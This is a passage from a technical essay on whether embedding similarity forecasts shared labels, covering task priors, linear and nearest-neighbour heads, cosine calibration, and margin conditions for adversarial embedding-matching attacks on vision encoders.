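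The formula also describes the loss on the images used to fit the head, which can be misleading. If there are no more images than embedding dimensions, the rows of F generally span every possible centred labelling. P is then −1/N for every pair of different images, and the head can fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) connect P to ordinary similarity in *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*. They study linear heads with a penalty λ on large weights. For each image, such a head outputs a weighted sum of the labels of all the training images, so it is also a kind of vote. The voting weights come from a kernel that multiplies each direction of the embedding space by s/(s + λ), where s is the variance of the embeddings in that direction.

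Without a penalty, every direction counts fully and the kernel is P. Under a heavy penalty, directions count roughly in proportion to their variance, and the kernel approaches the ordinary inner product of centred embeddings. In the four-photograph example, the variances are 100 and 1. With λ = 1 their weights are 0.99 and 0.5, and with λ = 100 they are 0.5 and 0.01, so a heavily penalised head can barely use the cat-or-dog number. The accuracy of a lightly penalised head is weak evidence about cosines, which nearest-neighbour accuracy tests directly.

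### A probability for every task

To average over tasks, Patel and Balestriero give each possible label graph a probability proportional to

exp( Σ Kᵢⱼ Gᵢⱼ / T )

where K is the centred similarity from some chosen encoder and T is a constant. (The positive-pair kernel of the previous section comes from the way pretraining produces views, whereas K comes from a finished encoder.) Graphs that join similar images become more likely.

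The exponent is a sum over pairs, so the exponential is a product over pairs. Adding a line between images i and j multiplies a graph's probability by exp(Kᵢⱼ/T), whatever other lines the graph has. The odds that the two images share a label are therefore exp(Kᵢⱼ/T) to 1, and the probability is σ(Kᵢⱼ/T), the formula from the first section. (If lines have no direction, each pair appears twice in the sum, but T can absorb the factor of two.)

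No photograph and no human label enters this derivation, so meaningless embeddings would produce equally precise probabilities.

The formula also ignores the number of classes. At zero similarity it gives 0.5, even for ten balanced classes, where the base rate is 0.1. It ignores the transitivity of labels too. If each line is drawn independently with probability one half, three images have exactly two of their three lines 37.5% of the time, which no labelling can produce. This problem grows quickly with the number of images. Ten images have about 35 trillion possible graphs, and only 115,975 of them correspond to a way of sorting the images into classes.

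Patel and Balestriero therefore also define a version that allows only graphs produced by labellings with q classes. This repairs the base rate too. There are q ways to give two images the same label and q(q − 1) ways to give them different ones, so for two images on their own

P[same label] = σ( K/T − log(q − 1) )

which is 1/q at zero similarity. With T = 0.1 and ten classes, a centred similarity of 0.2 now gives a probability of 0.45 instead of 0.88.

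With more images the formula stops being exact, because both images may also resemble a third one whose label affects theirs. Even with two classes, n images have 2ⁿ possible labellings, too many to enumerate, so Patel and Balestriero assign labels one image at a time. The probability that an image joins class c is proportional to exp(S/T), where S is the sum of its similarities to the images already in c. The program only keeps a running total of the embeddings in each class, so its running time grows in proportion to n. However, the first few labels are close to random, and the method can't correct them when it labels later images.

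### Whose similarity defines the tasks

Using an encoder to define the tasks used to compare encoders is circular. A flat prior, under which labels are independent of the images, avoids this circularity but doesn't distinguish good encoders from bad ones. If each image gets an independent random label with mean 0 and variance 1, the average kernel alignment is the sum of the diagonal entries of P, which equals the number of embedding dimensions. Every encoder with 4,096 usable dimensions would therefore get the same score, even an untrained one. An average over tasks can give better encoders higher scores only if some tasks are more likely than others.

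Harvey and colleagues prove a related result for measures that compare two encoders. If the labels of different images are uncorrelated, two popular measures, CKA and CCA, equal the average agreement between linear heads trained on the two encoders. A different assumption about which images tend to share labels changes the average.

In *GULP*, Boix-Adserà, Lawrence and colleagues (2022) avoid choosing a prior by taking the worst case. They define the distance between two encoders as the largest difference between the predictions of two penalised linear heads, over all tasks of bounded size. They tested it on 37 ImageNet networks by giving 5,000 images random labels and fitting heads to them. For each penalty they tried on the heads, the distance computed with the same penalty correlated best with the actual differences in predictions. If two encoders agree on every penalised task, the distance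 is zero. One encoder's centred and rescaled embeddings are then a rotated or mirrored copy of the other's, so all their cosines match. The distance is symmetric, so a large value doesn't show which encoder is better.

Patel and Balestriero do want to know which is better. They took 8,192 photographs from mini-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and used EfficientNet-B5, a convolutional network, to supply K. An encoder with centred cosines M then has an expected score of

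Σ Mᵢⱼ σ(Kᵢⱼ/T)

EfficientNet scored highest, ahead of more modern vision transformers, possibly because of the formula itself. When K/T is small, σ(K/T) is roughly 1/2 + K/(4T). Centred similarities sum to zero, so the score is then proportional to Σ Mᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ, which measures the agreement between the evaluated encoder and the one that supplied the prior. Among encoders whose similarities have the same overall size, the one that supplied the prior must therefore score highest.

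Their own check supports this. When they repeated the evaluation with other encoders supplying the prior, an encoder's average score was generally higher if it had also supplied the prior, though the variance of the score across tasks didn't show this pattern. So EfficientNet ranks first at least partly because of the setup. They don't report how many places the other encoders move when the prior changes, which somebody choosing an encoder would need to know.

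The score also depends on scale. An encoder whose centred cosines are all half as large as another's gets half the score, even if both rank the image pairs in the same order.

To test the formula, Patel and Balestriero drew two-class tasks from the prior, trained linear heads on 33 encoders, and found that the heads' accuracies correlated with the formula's values, though not perfectly. This supports using the formula to save the compute needed to train thousands of heads. Because EfficientNet-B5 supplied the prior for both the tasks and the formula, the result isn't evidence that people set tasks like these. Testing that would require counting how often images share labels in tasks people have actually set.

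### From a similarity to a probability

For one real task with r balanced classes, Bayes' rule splits the chance of a shared label into two factors:

odds of a shared label = 1/(r − 1) × (density of s among same-label pairs) / (density of s among different-label pairs)

The number of classes fixes the first factor. The second measures how informative the similarity s is.

Suppose an encoder gives same-label pairs similarities around 0.6 and different-label pairs similarities around 0.2, both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.1. The density ratio is then exp(40(s − 0.4)), and the probabilities of a shared label are:

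| Similarity | Density ratio | 2 classes | 10 classes | 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1 | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 55 | 98% | 86% | 5% |
| 0.6 | 2,981 | 99.97% | 99.7% | 75% |

These probabilities follow a logistic curve in s, like the Task Priors formula but with an offset that depends on the number of classes. The logistic shape is therefore reasonable when similarities have roughly this distribution, but the slope and offset have to be estimated from labelled pairs.

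Encoder papers usually report accuracies and seldom plot shared labels against similarity. However, Kumarasinghe, Bui and Ghanbarzadeh (2026), in *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training*, used pairs of real photographs labelled as showing the same lesion to calibrate a similarity threshold. They set this threshold to remove computer-generated skin images that were too close to a real training photograph.

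A threshold calibrated on one kind of label doesn't carry over to another, if only because the base rates differ. Two random photographs almost never show the same lesion, but they often share a diagnosis. Of the 8,012 training photographs, 5,364 show ordinary moles, so both photographs in a random pair show moles about 45% of the time.

The base rate also varies between classes within one task. Dermatofibroma, the rarest diagnosis in this training set, has 92 photographs. If a pair has a density ratio of 55, as in the middle row of the table, the probability that the two photographs share a diagnosis is 99% when one shows a mole but only 39% when one shows a dermatofibroma.

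### Nearest neighbours and linear heads

The most direct accuracy test pairs each image with the one most similar to it and checks whether their labels match. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026) uses this test on collections of species, shop products, landmarks and food. The usual test on ImageNet takes a weighted vote of several neighbours. *Growing to See* (2026) adopts DINOv3's version, which searches 1,281,167 labelled training photographs for the neighbours of each of 50,000 validation photographs. It tries four neighbour counts, from 10 to 200, and reports the best accuracy, which slightly favours the encoder.

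These tests use only the top of the similarity range. In the invented encoder above, a photograph has about 1,281 same-class candidates in the ImageNet training set and 1.28 million others. If their similarities were independent draws, the closest same-class photograph would have a similarity of about 0.92 and the closest of the others about 0.69. The nearest neighbour would almost always have the right label, even though a random pair at similarity 0.5 shares a label only 5% of the time. High nearest-neighbour accuracy therefore doesn't mean a moderate similarity is strong evidence of a shared label.

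The size of the collection also matters. With only one labelled photograph per class, the same-class candidate would typically have a similarity of 0.6 and the closest of the 999 others about 0.52. The ranges around these values overlap, so the same encoder makes many more mistakes.

Siméoni and colleagues published a broad comparison of encoders along with DINOv3 in August 2025. It included DINOv3's predecessor, DINOv2, as well as SigLIP 2 and PE (Perception Encoder), which learned from image-text pairs. They trained linear heads on the frozen encoders. In a separate retrieval test, they ranked a collection of images by cosine similarity to a query and scored how close the matches were to the top.

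| Test | DINOv3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | PE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Linear head, accuracy in %* | | | | |
| ImageNet | 88.4 | 87.3 | 89.1 | 89.3 |
| ObjectNet | 79.0 | 66.4 | 78.6 | 80.2 |
| iNaturalist 2021 (species) | 89.8 | 86.1 | 82.7 | 87.0 |
| Places205 (scenes) | 70.0 | 68.2 | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| *Ranking by cosine, average precision × 100* | | | | |
| Oxford landmarks, hard version | 60.7 | 58.2 | 25.1 | 32.7 |
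| Artworks in the Metropolitan Museum | 55.4 | 44.6 | 13.9 | 10.6 |
| Amsterdam streets, modern and archival | 56.5 | 48.9 | 15.5 | 23.1 |

On ImageNet, the four encoders' accuracies are within two points of each other, and a head that chooses among a thousand classes is right almost nine times in ten. Some of the remaining errors are mistakes in the labels. Siméoni and colleagues found that the same DINOv3 head's accuracy rose to 90.4% when they scored it against ImageNet's corrected labels, but fell to 81.4% on a new set of test photographs for the same classes.

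The upper half of the table shows only that the information is present somewhere in the embedding, by the argument about P. The lower half tests the cosines themselves, and the encoders differ widely on it. SigLIP 2 beats DINOv3 on ImageNet but scores only a quarter as high on museum artworks. EVA-CLIP, an image-text encoder with 18 billion weights, scores 87.9% on ImageNet and 0.5 on the artworks.

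The two halves also use different kinds of label. The heads predict categories, while retrieval looks for the same building or the same painting. Image-text pretraining may have discarded the details that identify a particular painting, since captions rarely mention them. Or the details may remain in low-variance directions that have little effect on the cosine, like the cat-or-dog number in the four-photograph example. Training a linear head to recognise individual artworks could distinguish the two explanations, because it would succeed only in the second case.

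### Tasks where similar images have different labels

Fine distinctions are difficult because the classes have so much in common. Two species of warbler, for example, may look alike, live in the same trees and be photographed by the same people. Suppose that in the invented encoder, pairs from different warbler species have similarities around 0.5 instead of 0.2. The density ratio at similarity 0.6 then drops from 2,981 to 1.6. A similarity of 0.6 still shows that both birds are warblers, but it is close to useless for telling the two species apart.

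How much this matters in practice varies a lot between encoders, and ImageNet accuracy predicts it poorly. In Siméoni and colleagues' comparison, Web-DINO, a self-supervised encoder with 7 billion weights, scores 85.9% on ImageNet, 2.5 points below DINOv3. On iNaturalist 2018, a collection of plant and animal photographs, it scores 65.3%, while DINOv3 scores 85.6%.

The number of classes explains only part of the difficulty, however. DINOv3's head is 20 points more accurate on iNaturalist 2021, which has 10,000 species, than on Places205, which has 205 kinds of scene. Every encoder in the comparison scores between 64% and 72% on Places205. This may be because scene labels are vague. A photograph of a restaurant terrace can reasonably have several labels, and if people disagree about which one to assign, an embedding can't reliably predict it.

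Pretraining can also remove information that a task needs. Patel and Balestriero point out that self-supervised pretraining has its own label graph, which joins all views of the same photograph and nothing else, as if every photograph were a separate class. Suppose one view is always a grey copy. The graph then joins a photograph of a ripe tomato and one of an unripe tomato to their respective grey copies. If the two copies look the same, an encoder that fits the graph perfectly must give all four pictures the same embedding, so no head can detect ripeness. Using mirror images as views can remove the difference between left and right shoes in the same way.

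This deduction assumes a perfect fit, which real encoders don't achieve. Users also take the output from before the projection head, and that output may keep some of what the loss discourages. The deduction therefore shows which tasks are at risk, but not how much accuracy they lose.

Nearest-neighbour tests can also miss an embedding's reliance on things that accompany the object. If most cats in a collection are on sofas and most dogs are on grass, an embedding that records only the background can do well on nearest-neighbour tests within that collection. Siméoni and colleagues tested for this weakness by applying heads trained on ImageNet to deliberately difficult collections such as ObjectNet. Franca, another self-supervised encoder, is 3.6 points behind DINOv3 on ImageNet and 24.5 points behind it on ObjectNet. Much of Franca's ImageNet accuracy evidently relies on regularities that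 don't hold in ObjectNet. DINOv3 relies on them less, but its accuracy still falls by more than nine points.

### The reliability of one image's embedding

An average over a dataset doesn't distinguish a clear photograph of a cat from a blurred one taken through a fence. In *Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation for Embedding Models*, Park, Julistiono and colleagues (2023) define the reliability of an image's embedding as the average performance on that image over many downstream tasks, using the best possible head for each task. They try to estimate this reliability without access to the tasks.

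Park and colleagues measure how well several encoders agree about an image by comparing its neighbours in each one. They take a set of reference images from the pretraining data, find the ones nearest to the test image in each encoder, and count how many appear in every list. Comparing the embeddings directly wouldn't work, because rotating all of an encoder's embeddings by 90 degrees changes the vectors, even though heads rotated to match would make exactly the same predictions. Rotation doesn't change which reference images are nearest, so it can't affect the count.

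They prove that an image is reliable if it has a reliable neighbour that stays close in every encoder. They also prove a partial converse, that an image with no consistent neighbours is either unreliable or unlike the pretraining data. For users with only one encoder, they create imitation encoders by adding random noise to that encoder's weights, choosing the amount of noise that spreads the scores of a reference set as widely as possible.

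In their experiments, the count correlated positively with downstream performance in every setting, while the correlations for competing methods varied widely and were often negative. The earlier paper *Embedding Reliability* reported that the density of training images around an embedding and the consistency of its surroundings often correlate strongly with accuracy.

These results support a local version of the central claim, that similarity forecasts labels better for images with a stable neighbourhood. But counting shared neighbours doesn't test whether they are reliable, which the theorem requires. If several encoders place a photo of a cat on a sofa among photos of terriers on sofas, they agree perfectly on the neighbours, but the label predicted from those neighbours is wrong. Encoders trained on similar data by similar methods could easily make the same error.

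### Cosines from different encoders

A cosine of 0.8 has no fixed meaning, partly because training at a low temperature brings all the cosines closer together. In the previous section's example, a perfectly trained SimCLR network gave a cat and a dog a cosine of −0.10 at T = 0.5, but the cosine would be 0.98 at T = 0.01.

Siméoni and colleagues used similarities between image patches to find objects. Their method joins two patches if the cosine similarity of their embeddings exceeds a threshold. They searched for a new threshold for each encoder because different encoders' embeddings have different distributions.

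The most detailed measurements come from text. *What Does a Cosine of 0.8 Mean?* (Tacheny, 2026) compared cosine similarities from six sentence encoders with human ratings of sentence similarity on a 0-to-1 scale. Pairs with a cosine near 0.8 had an average human rating of 0.763 for one encoder and 0.189 for another. People rated 24.5% of the test pairs at 0.8 or more, while the share of pairs with a cosine of at least 0.8 ranged from 17.5% to 84.5% across the encoders. One of the encoders with the highest cosines was trained at a temperature of 0.01.

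All six encoders nevertheless ordered the pairs about equally well, with rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.86. Tacheny therefore leaves the embeddings unchanged and converts each encoder's cosines with an increasing function fitted to 5,749 pairs rated by people. The simplest of the three functions he tries is σ(as + b), which is the Task Priors formula with a in place of 1/T and an added offset b. Patel and Balestriero assume the slope 1/T rather than fitting it to human ratings.

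On 1,379 new pairs, calibration reduced the average gap between scores and human ratings from as much as 0.359 to at most 0.039. Of the pairs accepted at a threshold of 0.8, 29% to 73% were correct before calibration, depending on the encoder, and 79% to 86% were correct afterward. Some differences between encoders remained because an increasing function cannot change the order of pairs, and any two encoders ordered them differently in 8% to 15% of comparisons.

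The calibrated values are also specific to the ratings used to fit them. On two other datasets, where people had rated sentences under different instructions, the values no longer matched the ratings, although the encoders remained comparable with one another. For images, one would instead fit the curve to label agreement, and the base rates above imply that it would need a different offset for each number of classes. *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) proposes the simpler precaution of checking whether an encoder's geometry makes its cosines reliable.

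A more basic objection is that training may not determine the cosines at all. *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?* (Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus, 2024) studies recommender systems that predict a user's interest in a film from the inner product of the user's vector and the film's vector. Suppose two films have the vectors (1, 1) and (1, −1), with a cosine of 0. If we multiply the first number in every film's vector by 10 and divide the first number in every user's vector by 10, all the predictions stay the same, but the cosine between the two films becomes 0.98. If we instead divide for the films and multiply for the users, it becomes −0.98.

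One common way of training such models scores these versions equally. When the embedding has as many dimensions as there are films, one of these versions makes the cosine between any two different films exactly zero. Steck and colleagues also simulated 20,000 users and 1,000 items in five known clusters, and found that ordinary rescalings of the same trained model greatly changed which items appeared similar. Penalising the two sets of vectors separately makes the answer unique, but they note that it may not be the best one.

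Bouhsine (2026), in *In Defense of Cosine Similarity*, replies that the problem comes from training on raw inner products. If training keeps every embedding at length 1, this kind of rescaling is impossible and the ambiguity disappears. SimCLR and CLIP both train on cosines, so the argument seems to apply to them.

For SimCLR, it covers only the output of the projection head, which users throw away. Multiplying one number in the encoder's output by 10 and dividing the matching weights in the projection head by 10 leaves the loss unchanged. The cosines that users compute could then change as drastically as those of the two films, while an unpenalised linear head would be exactly as accurate as before. Normalising the embeddings afterwards doesn't undo the stretching. DINOv3's retrieval scores are good evidence that training doesn't produce an absurd scaling in practice. The loss alone permits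 one, so explaining why it doesn't occur means looking at training practices such as weight decay.

Cosine similarities between the head's weight vectors need the same care. Nielsen and Grivas, in *What Cosine Similarity of Label Representations Can and Cannot Tell us*, prove that for any two classes of a standard (softmax) classifier, there is another classifier with identical probabilities in which the cosine between the two classes' weight vectors is 1 or −1. This is possible because adding the same vector to every class's weights changes all the scores by the same amount, which leaves the probabilities unchanged. A small cosine between the "cat" and "dog" weights therefore doesn't show that the head separates cats from dogs well.

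### Correlation on unaltered images

In all of these measurements, similarity and label vary together because both depend on what is in the picture. But someone can edit a picture to raise its similarity to another without changing what it shows. So if 95% of natural pairs above some cosine similarity share a label, that figure doesn't carry over to pairs edited to reach the same similarity.

Accuracy on natural images also doesn't measure how far a small change to the pixels can move an embedding. Two encoders could embed every natural photograph identically and still react differently to a slight change in one photograph. The closest test in Siméoni and colleagues' comparison uses ImageNet photographs damaged by common corruptions. DINOv3 has the lowest error score of the encoders they tested on it, 19.6, and Franca has 40.0. But these corruptions don't target a particular encoder, as an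 attacker's changes would.

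## How a moved embedding changes the predicted class

An attacker who moves the cat photograph's embedding close to a terrier's still needs the head to output "dog". A head is a fixed function of the embedding, so for common kinds of head we can work out how moving the embedding affects the prediction and how close it has to get to the reference embedding.

### Heads as votes among labelled images

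A nearest-neighbour head openly takes a vote among labelled images, and several other heads do the same thing less visibly. Tip-Adapter, for example, adapts CLIP to a new task using a few labelled photographs and no further training. Each photograph adds a vote for its own class, with weight

exp( −β (1 − s) )

where s is its cosine similarity to the new image. Up to a constant factor, this is the weighted nearest-neighbour vote of the first section, with β in place of 1/T and every labelled photograph taking part. Bendou, Ouasfi and colleagues (2025), in *ProKeR*, show that it is a modified version of the Nadaraya–Watson estimator, a classical method that predicts the similarity-weighted average of the known labels.

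Suppose the user has two labelled cats and two labelled dogs, and β is 5. The chosen image has similarity 0.8 to each cat and 0.3 to each dog, so the cats' votes total 0.74 and the dogs' 0.06. If an attacker moves the embedding until the similarities are the other way round, the totals swap too. (Tip-Adapter adds these votes to CLIP's own scores, which compare the image with captions such as "a photo of a dog". An embedding that matches a dog photograph gets that photograph's caption scores as well.)

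The least-squares heads of the last section, with a penalty λ on large weights, also vote. For these heads, known as ridge regression, *A Survey of Low-shot Vision-Language Model Adaptation via Representer Theorem* gives the prediction for a new image x as

f(x) = Yᵀ (K + λI)⁻¹ k(x)

In this 2024 survey's notation, k(x) lists the similarities between x and the labelled images, K holds the similarities of the labelled images to one another, and Y holds their labels. With one labelled dog (label 1) and one labelled cat (label −1), the formula reduces to

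f(x) = ( k(x, dog) − k(x, cat) ) / ( 1 + λ − k(dog, cat) )

if each image has similarity 1 to itself. The prediction is then simply the label of the more similar photograph.

With more images, the inverse matrix corrects for repetition. Suppose the user has two identical copies of a dog photograph and one cat photograph whose embedding is at right angles to theirs, with λ = 0.1. Each copy's vote has weight 0.48 and the cat's has −0.91, so the two copies together count for barely more than one photograph, whereas in Tip-Adapter they would count double.

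Without a penalty, the weights of the votes come from P, the projection matrix in Patel and Balestriero's formula for the lowest loss.

Most linear heads, however, are softmax classifiers, for which no such formula exists. Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2018), in *Representer Point Selection for Explaining Deep Neural Networks*, prove that these heads vote too, provided that training penalises the squared weights and runs until the gradient is zero. At that point the pull of the penalty on a class's weights exactly cancels the pull of the labelled images. The weights must therefore be a sum of the images' embeddings fᵢ, each multiplied by some number αᵢ, and the class's score for a new embedding f is

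score = Σ αᵢ fᵢ·f

For the usual cross-entropy loss and the class "dog", the weight αᵢ is proportional to 1 − pᵢ if image i is labelled "dog" and to −pᵢ if it isn't, where pᵢ is the probability of "dog" that the head gives to that image. Images labelled "dog" therefore count toward "dog", and all other images count against it. An image has more influence the further pᵢ is from its correct value, which is 1 for dogs and 0 for everything else. For example, a dog with pᵢ = 0.6 has 40 times the weight of one with pᵢ = 0.99.

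Votes against a class can explain some odd mistakes. Yeh and colleagues examined a network that had labelled an antelope as a deer. The training images that counted most against "antelope" showed antelopes alongside other animals and were labelled as the other animals. If an attacker's reference image resembles such photographs, the attack may produce votes against the target class.

To check the theorem on an existing network, Yeh and colleagues retrained the last layer of a CIFAR-10 classifier, with a penalty, to reproduce the original outputs. The outputs they reconstructed from the votes had a correlation of almost 1 with the originals. A last layer whose training stops early will follow the formula only roughly.

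### The margin condition

The votes explain why a dog-like embedding raises the score for "dog", but they don't guarantee that "dog" wins. For a linear head, there is a simple guarantee. Suppose the head gives class j the score w_j·z + b_j, where z is the embedding and b_j is a constant. At the reference embedding z_t, which the head classifies as "dog", the margin of "dog" over a rival class j is

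m_j = (w_dog − w_j)·z_t + b_dog − b_j

At the moved embedding z′, this margin differs by (w_dog − w_j)·(z′ − z_t). An inner product can't exceed the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality). So if z′ lies within a distance η of z_t, and

m_j > η ‖w_dog − w_j‖ for every rival class j

then the head outputs "dog" for z′ too.

In *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks*, Nern, Raj and colleagues (2022) prove essentially this condition for an image and a slightly altered copy of it, and bound how much robustness a head inherits from its encoder. They ask when a classifier withstands an attack, but their proof uses only the two embeddings, so it applies equally to a terrier and an altered cat. A wide margin protects the terrier's own label, but it also means the altered cat can get that label with an embedding further from the terrier's.

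With a margin of 1 and weight vectors that are 2 apart, the moved embedding is guaranteed to get the same predicted class as the reference if it is within 0.5 of it. For embeddings of length 1, that means a cosine similarity above 0.875.

With several rivals, the smallest ratio of margin to weight distance sets the limit. Suppose the margin over "cat" is 1 with a weight distance of 2, and the margin over "wolf" is 0.4 with a weight distance of 0.5. The ratios are 0.5 and 0.8, so "cat" sets the limit even though the score for "wolf" is closer to the top score. Each ratio is the straight-line distance from the reference to the boundary with that rival, and it stays the same if all the head's weights and constants are multiplied by ten.

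No single cosine similarity is high enough to fool every head. In the last section's four-photograph example, the indoor cat at (10, 1) and the indoor dog at (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 before any attack, yet a linear head labels both correctly. After rescaling to length 1, each embedding is about 0.1 from the head's decision boundary, so an attacker would need a cosine above 0.995 for the guarantee to apply.

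If embeddings keep their original lengths, even a cosine of 1 may not be enough to produce the same predicted class. Suppose the reference's margin is 1 because the weights contribute 3 and the constants −2. An embedding that points the same way but is half as long has a margin of 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, so the head outputs "cat". This may partly explain why Lei and colleagues found that attacks that matched cosines failed completely on some encoders where attacks that matched distances worked.

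Heads that vote by cosine similarity have a similar guarantee. In the Tip-Adapter example, suppose the reference has similarity 0.8 to the labelled dogs and 0.3 to the labelled cats. Moving a unit-length embedding by η changes its similarity to any labelled photograph by at most η, so the dogs' votes outweigh the cats' as long as η is below 0.25, half the gap between the two similarities. The same argument works for a head that uses only the nearest neighbour, if we compare the similarity to the closest dog with the similarity to the closest image of any other class.

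Meeting the margin condition is sufficient for an image to keep its predicted class under attack, but not necessary. Nern and colleagues attacked linear heads built on encoders that had been trained to resist attack, and every image that met the condition kept its prediction. With an encoder pretrained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, 42.2% of CIFAR-10 test images kept their correct label under attack, but only 13.4% met the condition. With an ImageNet encoder and photographs of landscapes and buildings, 85.3% kept their correct label and 56.2% met the condition.

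The gap exists because the condition assumes that the whole displacement points directly at the boundary. In 4,096 dimensions, a displacement of length 0.5 in a random direction typically changes the margin in the first example by only about 0.016. But an attacker's remaining error is unlikely to point in a random direction. It is the part of the path from the cat to the terrier that the attacker did not cover, so it tends to point back towards the cats.

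### Moving only part of the way

Suppose the attacker can't reach the reference because the limit on changes to the image is too tight. Let z₀ be the chosen image's original embedding, and consider the points on the straight line

z(t) = (1 − t) z₀ + t z_t

A linear head's margin changes at a constant rate along this line. If the margin of "cat" over "dog" is 3 at the chosen image and −1 at the reference, it is 3 − 4t in between. It reaches zero at t = 0.75, so the prediction flips after 75% of the way. In general, if the chosen image's margin for its current class is m₀ and the reference's margin for the target class is m₁, the flip comes at

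t = m₀ / (m₀ + m₁)

If the two embeddings are 4 apart, the moved embedding is still 1 away from the reference when it crosses the boundary. If the weight vectors are 2 apart, the margin condition guarantees "dog" only within 0.5 of the reference.

A reference close to the boundary is therefore a poor target. If its margin is 0.1 instead of 1, the attacker has to move the embedding 97% of the way to the reference, and even an embedding very near the reference may be on the wrong side of the boundary. If its margin is 9, moving the embedding a quarter of the way is enough.

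These margins depend on a head the attacker can't see. The attacker can pick a clear, typical photograph of a terrier, or train their own heads on a few plausible tasks and look for a reference with a consistently wide margin. When Lei and colleagues tried nine reference images, the average success rate ranged from 84% to 100%, and differences in margin could explain some of that variation.

With more than two classes, the line may pass through a third class's region. Suppose that between the cat and the terrier, the score for "cat" falls from 4 to 0, the score for "dog" rises from 0 to 4, and the score for "wolf" stays at 2.5. The head outputs "wolf" between 37.5% and 62.5% of the way. That is enough for an attacker who wants any wrong label, but not for one who wants "dog". Once the head outputs "dog", it continues to do so all the way to the reference, because a linear head's region for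 each class is convex.

The predicted class therefore changes to the target only if the embedding becomes more similar to the target than to every other class. The attack in *Does Target Alignment Mean Target Recovery?* (2026), which targets CLIP and two versions of it trained to resist attack, partly accounts for this. It rewards similarity to the text embedding of the target class, with a weight of 0.4, and penalises similarity to that of the true class, with a weight of 0.5 while the head still predicts the true class and 0.1 afterwards. Neither term penalises similarity to a third class such as "wolf".

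### How far a small change can move the score

Whether a small change to the input can produce the required move depends on the encoder. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari (2026), in *Generalised Eigenvalue Geometry of Semantic Adversarial Attacks*, derive a condition for a related attack, which rewords a sentence to change a two-class prediction. The attack has no reference, and any change of prediction counts as success. One encoder feeds the head, and a second, the proxy, measures how much the meaning has changed. The attacker must keep the proxy's embedding within a distance r of its starting point.

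They model rewordings as small steps u in a continuous space. To a first approximation, a step moves the head's embedding by J_M u and the proxy's by J_P u, where the matrices J_M and J_P hold the rates of change. With B = J_Pᵀ J_P, the attacker's limit becomes uᵀBu ≤ r². Let w be the head's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and let γ be the distance from the original embedding to the boundary. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality again, the largest possible change in the score is r√Σ, where

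Σ = wᵀ J_M B⁻¹ J_Mᵀ w

In this linear approximation, the attacker can flip the prediction if and only if

r √Σ > γ

For more than two classes, w becomes the difference between the weights of the correct class and those of its closest rival.

For images, the formula is simpler if the limit applies directly to the pixels. If it limits the straight-line distance between the two pictures, B drops out and √Σ is the length of the score's gradient, which lists how strongly the score responds to each colour value. If no colour value may change by more than ε, the largest change in the score is ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values. Suppose these values range from 0 to 1 and the score changes by an average of 0.0001 per unit of each value. If the attacker changes every value by 4/255 in the right direction, the score moves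 by about 0.24, even though each pixel contributes very little.

The linear approximation becomes less reliable as the change grows. If its error is at most e, a flip is certain only when r√Σ exceeds γ + e and impossible only when r√Σ is below γ − e. For small r, the bound on e grows with r².

Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari tested the condition on FinBERT, a classifier that labels financial sentences as positive, negative or neutral. For each of 185 sentences, they computed γ/√Σ, the smallest r at which the formula predicts a flip, and compared it with the effects of up to 40 paraphrases. They then considered pairs of sentences in which only one could be flipped by a paraphrase within a typical budget. That sentence had the lower γ/√Σ in 91% of pairs.

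However, the formula predicted the size of the change poorly. Every flip needed a larger r than it predicted. At the largest budgets, the formula classed about 97% of the sentences as vulnerable, but the paraphrases flipped only 39%. Some of that gap exists because there were too few paraphrases to try most of the useful directions.

Computing Σ requires the head's weights. Without them, it is still possible to compute the largest value Σ could take for any head, which corresponds to the direction in which the embedding moves furthest. For FinBERT, this maximum was typically between 30 and 110 times the value for the actual head, depending on how the rewordings were modelled. An attacker who only pushes an embedding as far as possible therefore moves it mostly in ways that barely change the head's output.

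An attacker who doesn't have the head can find a better direction by using a reference image. Moving from z₀ to the reference image's embedding z_t raises the margin of "dog" over "cat" by m₀ + m₁. This increase is positive for every linear head that labels both photographs as expected, so the same path crosses the cat-dog boundary of every such head.

### What the attacker has to assume

Identical embeddings get identical predictions, so an attacker who matches the reference embedding exactly doesn't need to know anything about the head or the labelled images used to train it. Whether a near match gets the same prediction depends on the head's margins, but the attacker can still try the attack without knowing them. *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) studies attackers with similarly limited knowledge, facing users who can fine-tune the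 encoder and change the downstream model's structure. Those attackers only want a wrong label, so they don't need to know whether a particular class exists.

An attacker who wants the label "dog" has to assume that the task includes that class. Lei and colleagues tested reference images of a butterfly, an elephant and a sheep, among others, on CIFAR-10, which has no classes for these animals. The head gave each reference one of its ten labels, and an altered image counted as a success if it got the same label as its reference. The success rate for the sheep was 100%, even though the head could not output "sheep".

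The head also has to classify the reference as expected. If it recognises 90% of dog photographs, an attacker who picks one at random as the reference has a 10% chance of aiming every altered image at the wrong class, however precisely the embeddings match. Using different references for different images makes it less likely that they all fail together, but doesn't lower the expected number of failures.

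Finally, the victim's system has to produce nearly the same embeddings as the attacker's copy of the encoder. Fine-tuning doesn't weaken the attack if it shifts or rotates all embeddings together, because the distances between them stay the same. If it moves the embeddings of the reference and the altered image separately, by at most s each, the distance between them can grow from η to η + 2s. With η = 0.1 and a permitted distance of 0.5 under the new head, the attack still works as long as s is below 0.2.

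Users fine-tune on natural images, however, and fine-tuning could move an altered image's embedding much further than it moves theirs. Lei and colleagues' attack still had average success rates of 84% to 100% on six fine-tuned encoders. They attribute this to the small changes that fine-tuning makes to an encoder's weights, but they don't report how far the embeddings moved.

Even if all these assumptions hold, the derivation shows only that the predictions agree. It doesn't show that the altered photograph still looks like a cat. If the attacker has changed it so much that people also see a terrier, "dog" is the correct label.

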